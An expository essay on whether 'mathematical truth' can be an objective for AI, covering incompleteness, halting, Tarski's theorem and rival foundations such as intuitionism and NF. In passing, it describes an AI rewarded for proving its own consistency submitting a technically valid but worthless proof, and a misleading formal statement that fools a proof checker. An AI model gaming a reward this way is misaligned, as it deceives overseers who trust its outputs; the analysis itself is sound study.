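# Mathematical truth as an objective for AI, given undecidable statements and rival foundations

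## What it means to aim an AI at mathematical truth

Mathematicians establish truths by proof, an argument that starts from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and reaches its conclusion by steps that other people can check. AI systems now produce such arguments in large numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, counts 722 papers in the batch that OpenAI released in October 2026. A sign error has since invalidated three of them.

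An AI told to find out what is true in mathematics will encounter questions that its axioms do not answer, and experts dispute whether some of those questions have a true answer at all. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that covers whole-number arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. Mathematicians also disagree about which axioms to accept, and a minority reject parts of the usual logic.

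### Theories and proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms in a formal language together with rules for deducing new statements from old ones. A computer must be able to check whether a text is a proof in the theory.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual theory of the whole numbers. PA builds the numbers from 0 with a symbol S for "the next number after", so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives 0 = 0, S0 + S0 = SS0 and 0 = S0 as sample statements in PA's language. The last is well formed but false.

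Two of PA's axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). In the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, the second axiom turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns S0 + 0 into S0, which leaves SS0. Longer proofs work the same way. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a reader can trace the last line back to the axioms. PA also has induction axioms, under which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a short program can recognise any of them, so proofs can still be checked mechanically.

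PA covers only whole numbers. The usual theory for mathematics as a whole is ZFC, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Its axioms are only about sets, but mathematicians construct numbers, functions and spaces from sets, so they can in principle restate almost any published theorem as a theorem of ZFC. When someone says that a result "has a proof" without naming a theory, they normally mean a proof in ZFC.

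### Models, consistency and soundness

A proof shows that a statement follows from axioms. Logicians use models to talk about what the statement describes. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. PA's axioms are meant to describe the standard numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on with nothing extra. PA also has models with further elements that come after all the standard numbers and can't be reached by counting from 0.

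Whatever a theory proves holds in all of its models, so a claim that fails in even one model has no proof in that theory. For example, the axioms of plane geometry without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines hold in the ordinary flat plane, where the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and in the hyperbolic plane, where the angles add up to less. These axioms therefore neither prove nor refute the claim that the angles add up to 180 degrees. Logicians call such a claim independent of the theory, or undecidable in it. Independence is always relative to some theory, and this claim becomes a theorem if the axiom about parallels is restored.

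A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless, because in the usual logic every statement follows from a contradiction. For a theory T, logicians write Con(T) for the statement that T is consistent. They can encode proofs as numbers, so Con(T) is itself a statement of arithmetic, roughly "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the structure it is meant to describe. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom that PA is inconsistent. This axiom means that some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = S0. In that case no standard number does, so the axiom is false of the whole numbers and holds only in models with extra elements. A reasoner who trusted the enlarged theory would never derive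 a contradiction but would still be wrong about the whole numbers.

### Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed a conjecture in a letter to Leonhard Euler. Its modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The blog Explaining Science (2019) lists six ways to write 100 as such a sum, from 3 + 97 to 47 + 53. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

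Any single case of Goldbach's conjecture is easy to test. A computer subtracts small primes from the even number, one after another, until the remainder is prime. In *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports that the program tried 15.4 primes on average for a million consecutive even numbers starting at 10^12. With two graphics processors, the program checked every even number up to 10^13 in about 26 minutes. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) hold the record, having confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*.

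Goldbach's conjecture is a universal arithmetical statement, which logicians call a Π1 statement. It claims that every whole number passes a test that a computer can finish. Checking individual cases can refute such a statement but cannot prove it. If the conjecture is false, some even number fails, and anyone who has that number can confirm the failure by subtracting each prime up to half of it and checking that the result is never prime. For a number just beyond the present record, this would mean trying roughly 5 × 10^16 primes, but the search would end. Llorente-Saguer's program tries only primes up to 10^8, so if it reported a failure, someone would have to check the remaining primes before announcing a counterexample.

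If the conjecture is true, the search for a counterexample never ends, and it never looks different from a search that is about to find one. Checking another trillion cases still leaves infinitely many unchecked. A proof would settle the question, but it has to cover all the cases at once by some argument about primes, and there is no guarantee in advance that PA or ZFC contains such a proof.

Even the finite part of the evidence is less solid than a counterexample would be. Llorente-Saguer's archive does not store a certificate for each number, so a sceptic has to repeat the computation. The first version of the program had two defects in how its parallel processes shared memory, and Llorente-Saguer had to run the whole range again.

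### Two harder cases

Con(ZFC), the statement that ZFC is consistent, has the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture. For Con(ZFC), the test applied to each number is whether it encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. One such proof would refute Con(ZFC), but mathematicians have found none in about a century of using ZFC. Unlike Goldbach's conjecture, Con(ZFC) is known to be unprovable in ZFC if ZFC is consistent, by another of Gödel's results. This raises the question of whether, and on what grounds, an AI that works from a set of axioms may believe they are consistent when the axioms themselves do not imply it.

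The continuum hypothesis, or CH, says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, the points on a line. Two infinite collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, and that there are more real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes CH. A computer could not print out a counterexample either, because a counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers that cannot be paired off with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers.

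The dispute over the continuum hypothesis (CH) is about whether there is anything to discover. Pluralists hold that incompatible theories can be equally legitimate, and many of them conclude that CH has no single truth value. That position is much harder to hold for Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would be an ordinary number that anyone could test.

### Three objectives

"Seek mathematical truth" could name at least three goals for an AI, and they come apart on quite simple examples.

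The **proof objective** is to have the AI prove theorems in a fixed theory, such as ZFC. Its main advantage is that a computer can check the proofs.

The software for this is a proof assistant, such as Lean, in which a person or an AI writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The proof can be found by any method, including guesses from a language model. A small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step obeys the rules, so bad guesses do no harm as long as the kernel is correct. This makes it possible to check proofs that no referee could read. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of primes, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the company's Claude model and made public in November 2026. According to the news agency IANS (2026), it consisted of a four-page note and nearly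 17.4 million lines of Lean. The kernel checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading "Goldbach conjecture" that replaces exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero. Its proof passed all six kernel checks, even though the statement counts the primes 3 and 3 as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20.

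Even if the formal statement is faithful, a proof in an unsound theory does not guarantee that it is true. An AI that works in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can fully satisfy the proof objective by deriving a falsehood, and every step of its proof will be correct. Choosing a sound theory removes that problem, but the proof objective provides no way to recognise one.

Aiming at truth also gives no guidance on which theorems to prove. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that joining existing theorems in pairs with "and" produces new ones. By their rough count, repeating this turns ten statements into a hundred, then ten thousand, then a hundred million. All of them are true if the original ten are, but they are not interesting to read.

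Under the **truth objective**, the AI should believe a statement exactly when it holds in the intended structure, which for arithmetic means the standard natural numbers. Proof is a means to that end, and perhaps only one of several. In his reply to Goldbach, Euler called the conjecture "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it" (in the translation Explaining Science gives). If the conjecture is true, his belief met the truth objective, but it achieved nothing under the proof objective because he had no proof.

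This is closer to what most people mean by seeking truth, but it is very hard to turn into a score because nobody has a list of the true statements of arithmetic to check the AI's answers against. The objective also treats a correct guess the same as a correct, well-founded belief. For CH, it assumes that there is one intended universe of sets, which pluralists deny.

Under the calibration objective, an AI instead holds degrees of belief and aims for them to match how often it is right. About nine in ten of the statements to which it gives 90% probability should be true. For example, ZFC settles in principle whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7, since a known procedure computes any digit, but no computer could carry the procedure that far. The truth objective requires a yes or no answer, whereas a sensible reasoner would give the claim a probability of about one in ten. Philosophers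 and computer scientists call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty, because the reasoner is missing the result of a deduction that nobody has carried out rather than a fact about the physical world.

By this standard Euler probably did badly, even if he was right. He had only small cases to go on, and patterns in them sometimes fail much later. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at n = 906,150,257. Goldbach's conjecture is supported by more than a long run of successes. Larger even numbers tend to have more ways of splitting into two primes, so one would expect any exception to turn up early. That is a reason to give it a much higher probability than Pólya's conjecture deserved, though still not to be certain.

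An AI can also be well calibrated without doing any mathematics. If it answered "one in ten" to every question of the form "is this digit of π a 7?", it would very likely be perfectly calibrated over a long run of digits without having calculated any of them. A useful objective would have to reward sharper answers as well, and it would need settled questions to score them against. Goldbach's conjecture may one day be one of those questions. CH poses a deeper problem, because assigning it a probability of one half assumes that it is either true or false and that one does not know which. If it has no truth value, the probability could at best be a forecast of something else, such as whether mathematicians will one day adopt an axiom that decides it.

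## The limits of proof found by Gödel, Tarski and Turing, 1931 to 1936

In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all". As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to write out classical mathematics as a theory with explicit axioms, and then prove this theory consistent by methods so elementary that nobody could reasonably doubt them.

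Hilbert called these methods finitary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives his standard example, strings of strokes such as 11 and 111, which one can write down, join and compare without using infinite sets. Proofs are also finite strings of signs. Proving a theory consistent in Hilbert's sense means showing, by finitary reasoning about such strings, that no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction.

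Hilbert also assumed that the standard theories were complete. A theory is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. If PA had been both sound and complete, an AI could have found every truth of arithmetic just by searching for proofs. Given a statement, it could have generated strings of symbols in order of length, checked whether each one was a proof, and stopped when it found a proof of the statement or its negation.

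In 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that his colleagues Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had already proved number theory consistent, and that Ackermann's proof for the real numbers lacked only one elementary theorem. Both claims were premature. On 7 September 1930 Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second theorem independently and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November, but Gödel had already submitted a paper containing both. Soon afterwards von Neumann found that Ackermann's proof was flawed.

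### Statements as numbers

Gödel's proof depends on a code that gives every statement and every proof a number. In a toy version, 1 stands for the symbol 0, 2 for S and 3 for the equals sign, so the statement S0 = S0 has the code number 21321. A larger code of the same kind can turn a whole proof into one long number. Any code will do as long as a computer can translate in both directions. Turing numbered computing machines in a similar way in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His number for a machine that prints 010101… without end has 47 digits and begins 31332531.

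Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers. Robinson arithmetic is a weak theory, with seven axioms about 0, S, addition and multiplication and no induction, but it proves the correct outcome of every calculation that a computer can finish. Below, T stands for any theory that includes this basic arithmetic, possibly after translation, as PA and ZFC do. If a number encodes a T-proof of a given statement, T proves that it does, and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't.

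Provability is harder, because a statement is provable in T when *some* number encodes a proof of it. If a proof exists, T can prove this from the proof's number. If none exists, T would have to rule out infinitely many numbers, which can't be done by checking them one at a time.

### A sentence about its own number

The next step is to construct a sentence about its own code number. Let F be any property of numbers that the language of arithmetic can express, such as being even. Then there is a sentence D that is true exactly when D's code number has property F, and T proves this equivalence.

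The construction starts from formulas with a blank in them, such as "__ is even". If n is the code number of such a formula, writing n into the blank produces a sentence, and d(n) is the code number of that sentence. A computer can calculate d(n) from n, so the language of arithmetic can express the function d.

Let b be the code number of the formula "d(__) has the property F". Writing b into the blank gives the sentence "d(b) has the property F", which we call D. By definition, d(b) is the code number of the sentence that results from writing b into formula number b, and that sentence is D.

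The construction guarantees only that D, a long and rather ordinary statement about numbers, has the same truth value as the claim that D's code number has the property F. Logicians often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has F, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, this wording suggests too much.

### The first incompleteness theorem

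In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions*, Gödel applied the construction to the property of not being provable in T. This gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T. T proves that G is equivalent to the statement that no number encodes a T-proof of G.

Suppose T proved G. Some number would encode the proof, and T would prove that this number encodes a proof of G. By the equivalence, T would then also prove the negation of G, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

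Suppose instead that T is consistent and proves the negation of G, which amounts to "some number encodes a proof of G". In fact no number does, and T can prove this for each number separately. T would therefore prove that some number encodes a proof of G, while also proving that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on without end. This is not strictly a contradiction, because no single finite proof combines all of these claims. Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption, ω-consistency, under which a theory never proves that a number with some property exists while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. Consistency does not guarantee ω-consistency. As Gödel pointed out, adding the negation of G to a consistent T gives a theory that is still consistent but not ω-consistent.

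In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough if one uses a different sentence. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller code number". Suppose that T is consistent and proves R, and let m be the code number of the proof. T can also prove, case by case, that no number below m encodes a proof of the negation. T then proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of the negation, so T refutes R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that T refutes R by a proof with code number m. T can prove that no number up to m encodes a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a code number larger than m, and the refutation would be a smaller proof of the negation. So T proves R, which again contradicts its consistency.

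Hence every consistent theory with basic arithmetic leaves some statement undecided, even if it also has false theorems. An AI with the proof objective can't avoid this by choosing a better theory. One can add G to T as an axiom, which gives G a one-line proof, but the enlarged theory has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem concerns only what a particular theory proves. Every statement is provable in some theory, so the theorem doesn't show that certain truths have no proof of any kind, as people sometimes think. The difficulty is finding new axioms that one has reason to believe.

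Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to some useful theories because they can express too little. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. Alfred Tarski proved the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations, and for elementary Euclidean geometry. The real numbers include the whole numbers, but the language of Tarski's theory cannot define which real numbers are whole. In principle, a program can decide every question that can be stated in these theories.

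### The second incompleteness theorem

The proof that a consistent T does not prove G is a short argument about numbers. A theory with a modest amount of induction can reproduce it, and PA has more than enough. Such a theory T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which only an inconsistent T can do. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

This was bad news for Hilbert, who wanted to prove strong theories consistent using a weak one. Gödel wrote that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because there might be finitary proofs that the system in his paper could not express. Hilbert's closest collaborator, Paul Bernays, was less hopeful. He wrote to Gödel that if the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* covers all finitary reasoning, then no finitary proof of its consistency is possible. Most logicians have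 sided with Bernays.

Consistency proofs are still possible by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers, a method that PA does not contain. A proof of Con(T) within T would be poor evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The result also depends on how one expresses consistency. Suppose that, following Rosser, one counts a proof of a statement only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. In a consistent theory, the same statements remain provable. But T can now prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 that counts. It proves that 0 is not 1, then checks that none of the finitely many smaller code numbers belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. An AI rewarded for proving its own consistency could submit this proof, which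 would be worthless because the statement it proves can be true even of an inconsistent theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, some authors doubt that the second theorem is as general as people usually assume.

### What consistency guarantees

If T is consistent, every universal arithmetical statement it proves is true, even if T is not sound. A universal arithmetical statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that every number passes a test that can be checked by a finite calculation. If the statement is false, some number fails the test, and T proves that it fails because the failure is the outcome of a finite calculation. T therefore refutes every false universal arithmetical statement, so it cannot also prove one unless it is inconsistent.

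- If T does not refute a universal arithmetical statement, the statement is true.
- If T is consistent and proves a universal arithmetical statement, the statement is true, because a consistent theory does not refute what it proves.

The first fact shows that G is true if T is consistent. G is equivalent to the universal statement that no number encodes a proof of G in T. If that statement were false, T would prove G.

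Goldbach's conjecture is likewise true if PA does not refute it, so a proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would also prove it true. No such argument works for CH, because CH does not claim that every whole number passes a test.

The second fact explains part of the appeal of Hilbert's plan. A mathematician who doubts that infinite sets exist could still use ZFC to prove things about primes. If ZFC is consistent, every universal arithmetical statement it proves is true, whether or not the sets in the proof exist.

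But consistency does not guarantee that other theorems are true. ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is a counterexample of the same kind as PA plus "PA is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the larger theory is still consistent. If the axiom led to a contradiction, ZFC would prove Con(ZFC), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The larger theory also proves its own inconsistency, because any contradiction in ZFC would be a contradiction in the larger theory. Gödel noted in 1931 that consistent theories of this kind exist.

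None of this conflicts with the two facts, because the false theorem asserts that a number exists and makes no claim about all numbers. If ZFC is consistent, every theorem of this theory of the form "every number passes the test" is still true. But one can't trust its proofs that a program will eventually stop. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, argues that even people who see no fact of the matter about CH should insist on more than consistency. If the axioms imply that a program halts, it should halt when run.

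An AI that works from a doubtful but consistent theory can therefore make reliable claims that a certain counterexample does not exist. If it claims instead that a number with some checkable property exists, a cautious user should ask to see the number. Neither fact applies to claims of a more complicated form, such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2.

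### The halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. Many textbooks instead credit him with proving that no program solves the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. A solution to either problem would give a solution to the other, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper, and that his machines run for ever by design. In 1952 Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument that the halting problem is undecidable, and Martin Davis introduced the problem's name in 1958.

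Suppose a program H solved the halting problem. One could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. The program q loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would not. When given its own text, q therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

H could have settled Goldbach's conjecture. It is easy to write a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not a sum of two primes, and H would have settled the conjecture by determining whether this program ever stops. Gödel had made a similar remark in 1931 about the decision problem, the search for a method that determines whether any given formula of elementary logic is valid. Such a method would have resolved Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's last theorem.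 In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proved that no such method exists.

Incompleteness can also be proved using programs. Let r be a program that takes the text of a program p and searches all T-proofs for one showing that p never halts on its own text. If r finds such a proof, it halts; otherwise it searches for ever. If r halted on its own text, it would have found a T-proof that it never halts on that text. But T would also prove that r does halt, since a run that halts is a finite calculation, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, r runs for ever on its own text and T does not prove this. If T also proves no false statements about programs halting, it does not prove that r halts either, so whether r halts on its own text is independent of T. Logicians have since written surprisingly small programs whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle.

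Because no program can solve the halting problem, no program can list all and only the truths of arithmetic. If one did, we could find out whether any program p halts by waiting for either "p halts" or "p never halts" to appear on the list. An AI is a program, so if its answers are final, it must either assert something false or leave some truths out. This holds whether it searches for proofs, guesses or adds new axioms as it goes along.

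An AI that may change its answers can do better on halting questions. It could start by answering "never halts" for every program, run all the programs in parallel, and change each answer when its program halts. Every answer would eventually be right, but nobody could tell which of the remaining "never halts" answers were final.

These limits apply to infinite sets of questions. For any finite list of programs there is a table of correct answers, and a computer could print it. Turing allowed that one might work out any given number of such answers, but not by a uniform process, so going further would eventually require "an essentially new method". Aaronson concludes that no algorithm chooses new axioms infallibly, but that an AI does not need to be infallible. To have an enormous effect, it would only have to be as good as people are, and the theorems do not rule that out.

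### Tarski's theorem on truth

No program can compute which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Tarski proved in the 1930s that the language of arithmetic cannot even define the set of true sentences. No formula of arithmetic holds of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic.

The proof uses Gödel's construction. Suppose such a formula, True(x), existed. Applying the construction to the property of *not* satisfying True(x) gives a sentence L that is true if and only if its own code number does not satisfy True(x). If L is true, its number does not satisfy True(x), so the formula excludes a true sentence. If L is false, its number satisfies True(x), so the formula includes a false sentence.

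Gödel had found this result before the incompleteness theorems. In 1930 he was trying to derive the consistency of the theory of the real numbers from that of arithmetic. This required a definition of truth, and he kept running into paradoxes. A first version of incompleteness follows from the result. The language of arithmetic can define which sentences PA proves but cannot define which sentences are true, so the two collections differ. If everything PA proves is true, then PA fails to prove some truths. This argument does not produce an example of an unprovable truth, and it relies on the notion of truth, which some philosophers in Vienna regarded as suspect. Gödel took care to leave truth out of the proof he published.

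Tarski's theorem limits the truth objective, because any scoring rule that arithmetic can define marks some answers wrongly. Suppose an AI answers "true" or "false" to questions of arithmetic, and a scoring rule gives one point for each correct answer and none for an incorrect one. If a formula of arithmetic defined this rule, then "the answer 'true' to question x earns a point" would define arithmetical truth, which the theorem shows no formula of arithmetic can do.

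This limit applies to every computer program used as a grader. It also applies to some graders that no one could build, such as one that could always tell whether a program halts, because the language of arithmetic can define which programs halt. An AI that can revise its answers is limited too. Arithmetic can define the answer on which a program finally settles, so no program settles on the right answer to every question.

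Arithmetic can define truth for the narrower class of universal arithmetical statements, because one of its formulas can express that no number fails the test. No program can always apply this definition, but it makes clear what the correct grade would be. ZFC, whose language is richer, can define truth for all of arithmetic because it can refer to the set of all whole numbers. But the language of set theory cannot define truth for set theory, so a grader for statements about sets would need a still richer language.

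### Whether minds outrun machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose that a machine produces exactly those statements of arithmetic that some human mathematician can come to know. Its output is then the set of theorems of a theory T. If T is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is not among them. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true, and so knows something that the machine does not produce. The same argument can be repeated for any other machine.

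The standard reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's proof shows that G is true *if* T is consistent, but T proves that conditional too. The mathematician gets further than the machine only by knowing that T is consistent, and Lucas's argument gives no reason to think that people can always know this. Lucas and Penrose have answered their critics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that arguments of this type fail.

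I find little in the history of logic to suggest that experts can simply see which theories are consistent.

In July 1932 Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to his own logical system, which Kleene and Rosser later proved inconsistent. Hilbert's announcement in Bologna is another example of misplaced confidence about consistency. Aaronson points out that human mathematicians are not absolutely certain that the theories they use are consistent, any more than machines would be.

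Deciding whether a theory is consistent can be as hard as settling a famous open problem. For example, PA with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true of the whole numbers, so the theory is consistent.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as x² + y² = 3 has whole-number solutions. The reasoning is that if the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine in arithmetic, then the machine's output omits some arithmetical truth that no human could ever know.

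Van Atten and Kennedy report in *Gödel's Modernism* that Gödel wrote, in a lecture text from about 1931, that his undecidable sentences were not absolutely undecidable, since one can always move to a higher system that decides them. From 1951 he used "absolutely undecidable" only for statements that human reason could not decide even with new axioms that are evident. He was inclined to think that there are none, because reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could not answer. He therefore believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he acknowledged that this belief did not follow from his theorems alone.

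The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person may well be a machine but unable to find out which one. Someone who knew that T captured everything they could prove, and that T was consistent, would know Con(T), which T does not prove. An AI might identify T by reading its own program, but it would still be unable to prove that T is consistent.

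## Rival foundations and the theorems they share, 1933 to 2026

Gödel's theorems apply to every consistent theory with basic arithmetic, so they give no reason to prefer one such theory to another. According to *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026), a large majority of research mathematicians consider the choice of foundation long settled and accept ZFC as adequate for everything they do. A minority use other foundations.

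Some rival foundations change the axioms but keep the ordinary meaning of "true". The philosopher W. V. Quine's New Foundations, for example, differs from ZFC over which sets exist. Intuitionism changes the meaning of "true", so an intuitionist and a classical mathematician can use the same sentence to make different claims. An AI can deal with a disagreement about axioms by naming the ones it used. A disagreement about meaning is harder, because the AI also has to know what its reader understands by "or" and "there is".

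### Truth as possession of a proof

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer developed intuitionism from 1907 onwards. He regarded mathematical objects as mental constructions and held that a statement is true only if someone has constructed a proof of it. Mathematicians who use the resulting logic, whatever their philosophy, call their work constructive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* explains how this changes the logical words:

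- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of "there is an n with property P" is a particular number together with a proof that it has P.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.

Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, by which "A or not A" holds for every statement A. Brouwer held that accepting this law in general means assuming that every mathematical problem has a solution, and he rejected that assumption in 1908, more than twenty years before Gödel's theorems.

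Brouwer accepted the law of excluded middle in finite cases. Every number is prime or not prime, for example, because one can test it for divisors. The law also implies that above any given number x there either is or is not a pair of primes that differ by 2. A search will find such a pair if one exists, but nobody has a method that would show that none exists. An intuitionist therefore declines to assert the claim for every x, but does not call it false. Constructive logic proves "not not (A or not A)" for every A, so nobody can consistently deny any single case of the law.

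The change also affects proof by contradiction. Suppose the assumption "no number has property P" leads to a contradiction. A classical mathematician concludes that some number has P, while a constructive mathematician concludes only that it is impossible for every number to lack P, and still wants an example.

Heyting arithmetic (HA), the constructive counterpart of PA, has the same axioms about numbers but omits excluded middle, so every theorem of HA is also a theorem of PA.

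### Restrictions on sets and on large numbers

Predicativists object to impredicative definitions. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) calls a definition impredicative if it defines a thing by means of a totality to which that thing belongs. For example, calculus defines the least upper bound of a set of real numbers as the smallest member of the collection of all its upper bounds. In 1918 Hermann Weyl tried to rebuild analysis without such definitions. *From foundations to applications* (2026) describes his rule, under which the condition for membership in a set of whole numbers may refer to all whole numbers but not to all sets of them. Weyl soon moved on to intuitionism, but later logicians turned his idea into exact theories.

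ACA₀ is one theory that restricts sets in this way. In *Finitist proofs of conservation*, the logician Harvey Friedman lists the result that ACA₀ proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers as PA.

Finitists accept only the elementary reasoning Hilbert had in mind, which logicians often identify with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Friedman's list includes a similar result for them. The theory WKL₀ refers to infinite sets and covers a good deal of analysis, but every statement it proves of the form "for every n there is an m passing this test" also has a finitist proof. A finitist can therefore use WKL₀ as a shortcut to proving such statements without believing in its infinite sets.

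Ultrafinitists doubt even very large finite numbers. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* recounts how Friedman asked Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a Soviet dissident and mathematician, whether 2¹ was a number, then 2², and so on towards 2¹⁰⁰. Esenin-Volpin always said yes, but he took longer to answer each time.

His reply illustrates why ultrafinitism is hard to write down as a theory. Some supporters propose the axioms that 0 is feasible, that the number after a feasible number is feasible, and that 2¹⁰⁰ is not feasible. These axioms are inconsistent in ordinary logic, since applying the second one 2¹⁰⁰ times contradicts the third. An ultrafinitist can answer that nobody could carry out a proof with about 10³⁰ steps. Hamkins objects in *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism* (2025) that this answer assumes ultrafinitism in the rules for judging theories, when the theory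 was supposed to explain it.

In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) propose replacing the fixed limit with a requirement that the work grow no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. This gives an exact theory, but one that does not prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, because writing 2ⁿ in binary takes n + 1 digits, which is exponentially more than the number of digits in n.

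### New Foundations

Russell's paradox shows that not every condition determines a set. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. ZFC avoids the paradox by mostly using conditions to pick out members of sets that already exist. Quine proposed a different remedy in 1937, called New Foundations (NF). In NF, a condition determines a set if its variables can be numbered so that y's number is one higher than x's in every part of the form "x is a member of y", and the two numbers are equal in every part of the form "x = y".

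The condition "x is not a member of x" fails this requirement, because x would need two different numbers. The condition "x = x" meets it, so NF has a set of everything, which is a member of itself. ZFC proves that no such set exists. In the 1950s Ernst Specker showed that NF also refutes the axiom of choice.

For decades nobody knew whether Quine's New Foundations (NF) was consistent. Ronald Jensen proved in 1969 that a variant with many memberless objects is consistent, even with the axiom of choice, but his method did not settle the question for NF itself. Holmes had claimed to have a proof for NF since 2010, and gave one long version of it in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (2015). The argument was so intricate that the question was settled only when Sky Wilshaw wrote a version in Lean. Wilshaw describes the result in *New Foundations is consistent* (2024) as a proof that NF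 is consistent if ZFC is.

According to the project's repository page, *New Foundations is consistent*, Lean verified the construction of a model of tangled type theory. Holmes had shown on paper in 1995 that New Foundations (NF) is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. Lean did not check Holmes's proof, which is much shorter and easier to check than the part Lean verified.

Consistency guarantees that the universal arithmetical statements NF proves are true, but it gives no reason to believe that a set of everything exists. Holmes considers NF's philosophical prestige "largely illusory".

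### Type theory and univalent foundations

ZFC has one kind of object, the set, and constructs everything else from it. This produces questions that no mathematician cares about, such as whether 0 is a member of 2. The answer is yes if 2 is encoded as the set {0, 1} and no if it is encoded as {1}. In type theory, each object comes with a type, such as "whole number" or "function from whole numbers to whole numbers", and the question is not well formed. Trélat and Pouillat (2026), in *ZFLean*, describe this as a contrast between foundations based on collection and foundations based on construction.

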